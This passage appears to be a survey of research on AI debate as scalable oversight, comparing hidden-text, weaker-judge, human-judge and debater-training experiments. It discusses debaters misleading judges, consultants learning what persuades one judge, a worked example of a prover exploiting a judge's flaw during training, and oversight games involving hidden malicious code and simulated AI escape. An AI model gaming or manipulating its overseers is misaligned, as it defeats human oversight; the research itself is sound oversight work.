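The author then suggested a test that researchers could run once GPT-5 was available. GPT-5 would debate with GPT-4 as the judge and nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better alone. If debate did not improve on GPT-4's own answers, the author would become less confident in debate. Carro and colleagues later ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Weaker models mostly did not improve, although some were already right about 85% of the time and had little room to do so.

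### What a low starting point can conceal

Hiding the text also affects how large the gain from debate looks. Suppose a judge who relies on debate transcripts is right 76% of the time, whatever the task. Debate would appear to add 28 points on hidden stories, where GPT-4-Turbo scores 48% alone, but would lower the score by four points on a task where the judge scores 80% alone.

The obvious alternative to debate is to ask the overseer directly. In a hidden-text experiment, this performs badly only because the researcher has removed the text. A low baseline is still appropriate if future overseers would do little better than guess, but an experiment representing them would need questions on which the judge is close to guessing even with all the material.

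A judge who cannot see the text may also benefit mainly from having someone find the relevant passage. Kenton and colleagues cite two results from Khan and colleagues that suggest this. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and more rounds did not help. If the opening statements already contain everything the judge needs, letting each side expose flaws in the other's case may not help, although this is supposed to be one of debate's main strengths. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that human overseers of advanced systems would have anything as reliable as software that checks quotations.

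### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues objected that earlier research had weakened the judge artificially, by withholding information on a single task. They therefore ran the same protocols on nine question sets. In three of these, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. They took 128 questions from each set and gave the judge two possible answers for each question.

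| Type of task | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Hidden article | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation |
| Closed (no article) | MMLU; TruthfulQA; GPQA; GSM8KQA (school mathematics problems); PrOntoQA (logical deductions from stated premises) |
| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

The closed tasks create different kinds of gap. PrOntoQA states every premise and GSM8KQA gives every number, so a judge who gets them wrong lacks computation. MMLU and TruthfulQA depend more on remembered facts, and GPQA requires both specialist knowledge and reasoning. Poor results on the closed tasks as a group therefore do not show that debate fails when the judge lacks only computing power.

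GPQA appears both in a closed form and with a specialist's explanation that only the debaters see. The questions are the same, but comparing the two forms does not isolate the effect of hiding information from the judge, because the explanation also changes what the debaters know. It lets them work out the right answer to questions on which they may otherwise be guessing. If debate works better with the explanation, the reason could be that the judge depends more on the debaters, that the debaters know more, or both. The significance tests reported by Kenton and colleagues combine all tasks of the same type, so they do not test this pair separately.

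Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant in the main tests. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater chose the most persuasive of four drafts for every turn. Four models served as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

The table compares each judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy when it answered alone without an article.

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate on closed tasks |
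|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-article tasks, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it received the article and answered alone. Giving the judge the article therefore helped more than debate did. On the image questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

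Debate did beat assigned consultancy on both the hidden-article and the closed tasks, but that is the weak baseline discussed earlier.

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges on the closed tasks. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any protocol, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage against debaters based on the same model. One of the two informative judges improved, but the other did not clearly improve. The improvement is also fragile, because a standard correction for testing two judges would require a p-value below 0.025.

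The clearest evidence against the third premise comes from Gemini Pro 1.0. As a judge with the same debater model, it gained from debate when an article was hidden but had no clear gain on the closed tasks, where nothing was hidden. The closed tasks also left less room for improvement. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 84% of their questions correctly on its own, so if a weaker judge scored 75%, matching the debaters would raise its accuracy by only nine points. With five closed tasks of 128 questions each, a real gain of three or four points could easily go undetected. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from debate on the closed tasks, but not with one as large as the gains when articles were hidden.

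### Judges who miss the flaw they are shown

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

When Khan and colleagues' human judges reached wrong verdicts in debates about hidden stories, faulty logic contributed only 2% of the time, far less often than the honest debater's poor use of evidence. The comparison with the model judge is loose, since these judges were people and the model's results come from a dozen transcripts. Still, it shows a problem that hiding a text avoids. A judge that gets a logic problem wrong because it reasons badly may reason just as badly about the debate, while a judge who cannot see a story may be perfectly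 able to recognise a decisive quotation.

The TruthfulQA errors had more varied causes. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour. In two more, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question. The honest debater argued poorly in another two, and the judge made a logical error in one. Settling the last debate required verified outside information, as it does in debates about a hidden text when the debaters cannot verify quotations.

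Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference or reduced their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then replaced the debaters' reasoning with their own, which was worse. Reducing debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. In theory, debaters help a judge who lacks computing power by narrowing a dispute over several moves, but these debates showed no sign of that benefit.

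### When a prover argues for the answer it prefers

When a consultant argued for the answer it would have given on its own, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

A protocol can give a better training signal without making the judge more accurate overall. In an invented example, a prover is right on 84% of questions. In consultancy, where the prover argues alone, the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.10, or about 81%. In debate, where an opponent argues against the prover, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so accuracy is 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.40, or about 80%. But debate would reward only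 60% of the prover's mistakes, compared with 90% in consultancy.

On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate. On the closed and image tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate after either protocol, while weaker judges did better after consultancy. Judges can score well here by simply agreeing, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether they can detect mistakes.

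The protection an opponent gives against wrong answers seems to carry over to tasks without hidden information better than the gain in accuracy does. This is useful evidence for debate, but it concerns a different claim from the one in the analogy. Even if a judge detects more of a prover's mistakes in debate than in consultancy, it may not answer better than it would alone.

### Stronger debaters

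Khan and colleagues' most hopeful result was that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. If this held generally, supervision would improve as AI systems did. In the 2024 discussion, the paper's author said the team had tested this only on QuALITY and would like to see it tried on other question sets, even ones where debate did not beat direct answering.

Kenton and colleagues tested five debaters made from four models. Two of the debaters used Gemini Pro 1.5, one writing a single draft and the other picking the best of four. The debaters met in 512 pairings and made only opening statements, which Gemini Pro 1.5 judged. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings and compared each debater's rating with how accurately Gemini Pro 1.5 judged that debater's debates.

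All debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. On the hidden-article tasks, debaters with higher ratings also led judges to more accurate verdicts. On the closed tasks, both ratings and accuracies varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when the article is hidden, so debater quality matters more. In the earlier study, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with a debater's strength, but their data showed no clear trend of this kind.

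Choosing the best of four drafts, a stand-in for training, appeared to raise a debater's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. The strong link between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore depend on the kind of task, and perhaps on how a debater becomes persuasive.

### How much the missing gain shows

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. Developers train language models largely to answer questions directly, and often evaluate them that way. Judging a debate is probably less familiar to the models, so the comparison may favour direct answering. The same models might gain more from debate after some practice at judging.

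An earlier trial gives this idea limited support. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people, together with the correct verdicts, and its accuracy as a judge rose to that of an untrained Claude 2.1. Also training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. But both the training debates and the tests used hidden stories, so the trial does not show that practice would help a judge follow an argument about logic or mathematics.

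Other limitations could make debate look better than it is. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debaters were not trained to win debates and may have been poor at defending wrong answers. All the judges were language models. People might follow the arguments better, but a much more capable AI system might confuse them in ways these debaters could not.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sums up this literature more strongly, concluding that debate has helped when the AI system knows more than the judge and that judges gain little once this difference is removed. That is a fair summary of the average result, but it rests on the same few studies, including the one in which GPT-3.5 did gain. It also treats removing a hidden text as removing the knowledge gap, although a stronger model may still remember facts that the judge does not.

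According to Shah and colleagues, hiding information from the judge preserves its reasoning but leaves out differences in reasoning and persuasiveness that future overseers will probably face. Using a less capable model as the judge can represent more of these differences, they say, but that model may understand arguments so poorly that its verdicts become a very noisy training signal. The gap between two language models may also differ from the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

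Researchers also have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Ordinary human feedback may already work well on a simple task, leaving debate little to improve. If the task is very complex, current models may be unable to debate it well enough for training to start. A failed experiment is therefore hard to interpret, because the protocol, the judge, the debaters or the task could have caused the failure.

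### Where the analogy holds

The third premise fails because the help a judge can use depends on why the judge is having difficulty. Results from hidden-text experiments carry over best when the future overseer can assess evidence well but has too much material to search. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system writing a legal contract several thousand pages long. A human lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but could quickly judge a possible flaw that a second AI system pointed out in a few lines.

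The lawyer has the whole contract, so the gap is computational under the definitions used here. In practice, though, the lawyer is in a similar position to a judge who sees only verified quotations from a hidden story. Both need someone to find the decisive passage, and both can understand it once they see it. The lawyer is slightly better off, because they can read the surrounding pages to check whether a quotation is misleading.

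Hidden information is a much weaker stand-in for a gap in ability when the difficulty lies in the reasoning itself. A long proof may have no decisive passage that an overseer can recognise without following the mathematics. Pointing out the disputed step is not enough if the overseer would still misjudge it. In the PrOntoQA transcripts, a judge as capable as the debaters misjudged such steps in short logic problems.

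## Experiments with a weaker judge who sees everything

Researchers can also study a gap in reasoning ability directly by giving a weaker judge all the information the provers have. Elasky and colleagues did this in May 2026 with programming problems and grid puzzles. They used proposer-critic debate, in which the judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. One model played both the proposer and the critic.

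### Critics for code and puzzles

The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition tasks in which a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Participants do not see the tests, but the problem statement specifies what a correct program must do. The puzzles were the 120 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, where an answer is correct only if every square of the output grid is right.

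Accuracy can be misleading when most answers are correct. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 75% accurate but catches no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *macro-F1*. For wrong answers, F1 is 2T / (2T + M + A), where T is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, M is the number of wrong answers it approves, and A is the number of right answers it rejects. F1 for right answers is calculated the same way with the labels swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that approves 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, only five points higher, but its macro-F1 is 0.73.

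The main baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by the debater model | Solved alone by the judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
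| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. The judges in those three also did 14 to 19 points better with a critic than when they saw only the problem and the answer. This is a stronger result than Kenton and colleagues found on tasks without a hidden article, where debate did not reliably beat the judge's own answers. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

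Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the approval rate for wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, while judges rejected about as many right answers in both. A critic could name an input that made the program fail, or an example grid that the proposer's rule did not reproduce, and the judge could test that claim.

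More argument without a critic did not have this effect. Hearing two independent consultants instead of one changed the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's by almost 6 points.

### What the judge needs from the critic

The difference in solve rates does not explain where debate helped. The larger Qwen pairing had the smallest difference, 8.5 points, and gained a lot from debate, while the smaller Qwen pairing had a difference of 13.2 points and gained nothing.

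Elasky and colleagues also ruled out a second explanation, that debate helps whenever a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of the debater model in all five pairings, including the two that failed. They propose a condition with two parts instead:

1. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer.
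2. The judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check, instead of as testimony to summarise.

In the two pairings that failed, any advantage the critic had over the judge at classifying answers was small enough to be noise. To test the second part, the researchers checked the judges' written explanations for signs that a judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, these signs appeared in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts after debate. In the failed pairings, the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smaller Qwen judge.

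Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether the second part matters separately. If the critic has no advantage, careful checking adds little. The first part may also be too strict, because a critic that is no more accurate than the judge could still help by making different mistakes. Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis supported by five pairings, and say they cannot cleanly separate it from broader differences in ability between the models.

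In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic would have scored about the same. The explanations suggest that these judges did more than copy, but a correct verdict does not prove that a judge understood the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a stricter test. It contains long solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. One subset contains arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but do not identify its errors, so a judge that accepts one has the right verdict for the wrong reason.

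The critics also argued for what they believed, so Elasky and colleagues tested whether a well-meaning critic can expose a proposer's mistakes, but not whether a judge can resist a critic trying to mislead it.

### A stronger judge, and a shorter debate

For the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers reran the verdicts with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge and left every answer and argument unchanged. This is close to a test of thinking time, because the new judge has the same material as the old one and is more capable, although a larger model may also have stored more facts in training.

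| Material given to the judge with the problem | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge found most of the mistakes without a critic. The judge's macro-F1 after debate hardly changed.

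The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. A simpler prompt raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 after consultancy to 77.4, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. The gpt-oss pairing still showed no gain with the simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the puzzles with it.

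Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The critic could often point directly to a failing input, unlike in the halving debate over the penalty account, so later rounds had little left to narrow down. The result supports having another model check an answer once, which takes less computation than a debate, but it gives no evidence for the longer exchanges that the theory relies on.

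### People judging unfamiliar facts

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned whether the supercomputer Frontier was the world's first public exascale machine, capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second, or the first public petascale machine, a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement of a pair over three turns of up to 100 words.

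Each person judged one pair before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group that used assigned consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group, which the percentages imply had about 92 people, happened to start below chance, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. For a group that size, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another group read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with other participants. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. This change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy after debate across both groups was about 61%, which would be unlikely by chance. Debate does seem to have helped people,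 but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

People's confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion added nothing to what people had learned from reading the debates.

#### Whether these judges lacked knowledge or computation

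The judges lacked information even though the experimenters hid no document from them, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone which record a supercomputer set in 2022. They were in some ways worse off than the judges in the experiments with hidden stories, because no software checked the debaters' claims against a source. If debaters can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it, two equally good debaters should leave the judge at 50%, as with the coin in the sealed box. People may have done better than that because they knew related facts that made some claims less plausible. The models may also have been worse at defending falsehoods than truths. We can't tell these explanations apart from this experiment, and a weakness at defending falsehoods would offer little protection against a model trained to win.

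Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The judges saw only the arguments, so part of GPT-4o's advantage over them came from access to documents, much as in the hidden-story experiments.

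| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The main result is that judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but debate's seven-point gain over the judges' own starting accuracy is more informative. Consultants changed a judge's answer 75% of the time when they argued against a wrong answer and 51% of the time when they argued against a right one. Even without an opponent, they were therefore more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but not by enough to make a randomly assigned consultant useful.

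Rahman and colleagues also measured how well confidence matched accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy.

### Models judging the same facts

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. The models started with much higher accuracy than people, probably because many of the facts were in their training data.

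| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The arguments lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to about chance. According to the paper's title, people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not, but people also had far more room to improve. Even after debate, most of the models were much more accurate than the people.

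To give the models something to correct, the researchers told half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, which lowered accuracy before debate to about 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Its copies with true beliefs became slightly more accurate, while those with false beliefs became less accurate. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

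### A calculator for the provers

The calculator experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues comes closer to isolating computation. They used 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as provers. Only some of the provers had a calculator.

Their main measure is the *agent score difference*, which is the reward a prover would get for arguing for the right answer minus the reward it would get for arguing for the wrong one. If the judge gives a truthful prover's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying prover's answer 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge that believes every prover equally produces a difference of zero, so the measure does not reward simple trust.

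For their results, the researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument from one prover, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate was far better than consultancy but only slightly better than no help. With simultaneous debate, the scores correspond to an average probability of about 85% on the correct answer, compared with 81% for the judge alone. Extra turns did not improve debate. Letting the judge question a single prover did much more harm than showing it one argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gave the prover more chances to manipulate the judge.

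The calculator probably mattered little. The averages combine provers with and without one, and the researchers had asked the model that wrote the wrong answers to make conceptual errors instead of arithmetic ones. A calculator does not help a prover notice that a solution subtracts the wrong quantity. We therefore learn more from the experiment about a weak judge facing stronger models than about unequal tools.

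### Provers that may change their minds

In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposed that models collaborate rather than argue as opponents. Two different models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step behind the disagreement, and discuss it for up to five turns. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

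The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other specialist fields. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the better consultant | 64.6% |

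Debate appears to add 30 points to the judge's own accuracy, but most or all of this gain could come from reducing the options to two. Because one of the two consultants was always right at the start, picking one of their answers at random would score 50%. The debates did not help these judges tell which consultant was right.

Disagreement resolution did better because the consultants usually agreed on an answer themselves. They did so in at least 96% of cases, and the judges adopted that answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judges did almost no oversight. A user who knew which consultant was usually better could have ignored the discussion and scored slightly higher.

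Disagreement resolution had the largest advantage over debate with the weakest judges. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the consultants, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions. Debate was better by about 3 to 4 points for the two stronger groups of judges. A judge who cannot evaluate conflicting arguments does better if somebody else resolves the conflict, provided that the consultants are honest, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes. If a deceptive consultant persuaded the other, the judge would see both consultants agree on a false answer and hear no argument against it.

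### Widening the gap

The studies so far compare a handful of judges and provers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the difference in strength between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model oversees and the other tries to defeat oversight. They gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers.

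In their model of this relationship, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, like a toddler at chess. On the upper plateau, further ability does not help because play is already as good as it can be, as in noughts and crosses. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game, but the researchers often needed only part of the curve for the oversight games.

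In debate, a judge's rating rose with its general ability, while a debater's rating stayed about the same as its general ability increased. A stronger debater argues better for both sides, so its extra strength largely cancels out. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues tested. The judge could not see the source article when a set had one, so some of these debates involved hidden information as well as weaker judges.

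In a game closer to pure computational asymmetry, one model hid a malicious change in a program and another inspected the whole program. More capable attackers won more often, mainly because their changes were more likely to work as intended. When the changes did work, more capable attackers were no better at hiding them.

The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's. They allowed *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and two steps that each succeed 70% of the time would both succeed only 49% of the time.

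| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

Debate's top ranking means little because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap widens, the estimate for debate approaches 50%. These figures are also extrapolations from fitted lines rather than observations of nested oversight, and they are based on the assumption that neither side reaches the upper plateau.

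### How the studies compare

| Study | Source of the judge's disadvantage | Measure of the gap | Main baseline | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker reasoning on visible problems | Solving and checking accuracy | Open consultancy | 14 to 16 macro-F1 points better in three pairings, no clear gain in two |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Unfamiliar facts | Accuracy before debate | The same judges before debate | 16 points better |
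| Carro and colleagues, models | Weaker models | Benchmarks and accuracy before debate | The same judges before debate | From 25 points worse to 6 points better |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources seen only by the debaters | Accuracy before debate | Assigned consultancy | 10 points better than consultancy |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Weaker model, sometimes with unequal tools | Difference between models and tools | Judge alone and consultancy | Slightly better than the judge alone |
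| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* | Weaker models on specialist questions | Accuracy when answering alone | Debate was itself the baseline | About the same as a coin toss |
| Engels and colleagues | Weaker models, sometimes without the article | Chatbot Arena ratings | Chance | Close to chance with a 400-point gap |

Only the first and fifth studies gave the judge problems that were hard mainly because the answer was hard to work out. The specialist questions used to test disagreement resolution require both knowledge and reasoning, and the two studies with people mostly tested missing knowledge. The strongest evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks computing power therefore comes from three pairings of models in one study, where the judge could usually test an objection by following a program or comparing two grids.

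The measures of the gap also capture different things. Benchmark scores and Chatbot Arena ratings combine knowledge, reasoning and persuasiveness. Accuracy before debate shows how much room there is to improve, but not whether the judge can follow the arguments. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the judge checked answers, which is closer to what the protocol needs.

### Judges that are too weak or too strong

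How much a critic helps depends on how much more accurate it is than the judge and how often the judge can use its reasoning. Suppose a critic classifies 90% of answers correctly, and the judge follows its reasoning on some questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, and relies on its own opinion on the rest. The judge's gain in accuracy is then the share of questions on which it follows the critic, multiplied by the difference between 90% and the judge's accuracy without the critic.

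In an example with invented numbers, a weak judge that is right 55% of the time alone and can follow 5% of the critic's arguments gains less than 2 percentage points in accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time alone and can follow 70% of the arguments gains 14 points. A strong judge that is right 88% of the time alone and can follow 95% of them gains less than 2 points, because it already knows almost everything the critic could tell it.

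The upgraded Qwen judge fits the description of a strong judge, and Gemma 3 4B fits that of a weak one, except that it lost accuracy, which the calculation does not allow for. A judge that cannot tell good arguments from bad ones may abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the asymmetry is moderate, and cite a similar pattern in Kenton and colleagues' results. They call this tentative because they did not vary the asymmetry directly, and they note that human judges, for whom it was presumably largest, did benefit. But the human judges mainly lacked facts, and someone who doesn't know a fact can still be good at judging an argument about it.

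For computational problems, the middle range refers to a judge's ability to check answers, which may differ greatly from its ability to find them. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but gained as much from debate as a Qwen judge that solved almost two-thirds of its programming problems. A judge can be much worse than the provers at finding answers and still benefit from debate, as long as it can test the specific objections that a critic raises.

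Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between critic and judge on the intended kind of task before using debate to produce training rewards. That measurement requires verified answers. For questions too hard for any available expert, developers would have to measure the difference on easier questions and assume it stays similar as questions get harder.

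## Training provers against a limited verifier

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can help a weaker judge label answers, but they did not train a model on those labels. Training is a harder test because, unlike prompting, it changes how the provers argue. It moves them towards whatever the judge rewards, including arguments it rewards by mistake.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong, that claim a professor has checked them. If a model makes this claim once in a thousand answers, an inference-only experiment would almost certainly miss the problem. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would rarely reveal it either, because only about 1.6% of those sets would contain the claim. In training, however, answers with the claim earn a higher average reward than right answers without it, so the model makes the claim more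 and more often. Once every answer includes it, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Theoretical guarantees also assume trained provers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that scalable oversight research should centre on learning, because people who cannot compute an answer need a way to teach a model to compute it as well as to check the result. Theorems about which answers a judge can certify cover only the checking.

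If the experimenter assigns the answer a model argues for, training changes only how well the model argues, and the main result is the judge's accuracy. If the model picks its own answer, researchers can also measure how often the trained model is right, which is what a user cares about.

### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters against a judge with limited information. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to two-answer QuALITY questions. The judge could not see the story each question was about, but software verified the debaters' quotations from it. Because earlier debaters at the company had failed to engage with their opponents, each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. After each debate, reinforcement learning rewarded the winning argument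 by the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers and penalised the losing argument by the same amount. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

The judge's accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The 73.1% and 77.7% figures each average over weak and strong debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. The debaters also became better at winning, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy.

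Arnesen and colleagues did find such a link in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, did not learn while the debaters trained. They had already trained it on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, partly because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and each spoke twice.

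The debater first learned to imitate earlier debates. The team then used a variant of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which gives a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write the better one. Whenever the debater in training had to speak, it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward, r, was the average probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer at the end. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one speech was better. This variant also uses the size of the difference, by training the model to prefer the first speech with probability

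σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

where σ again converts any number into a probability. If the two speeches lead to 70% and 60%, the target is σ(0.7), or about 67%, so a narrow win has less effect than a clear one. The correct answer plays no part in the reward.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, compared with 31% for the version that had only learned to imitate. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in the same way also made them more persuasive, with the judge believing them about half the time, up from 36%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

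Training also changed how the models argued. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after training, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' change was barely significant. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of what they quoted repeated their first. An untrained GPT-4o judge largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), so the consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge.

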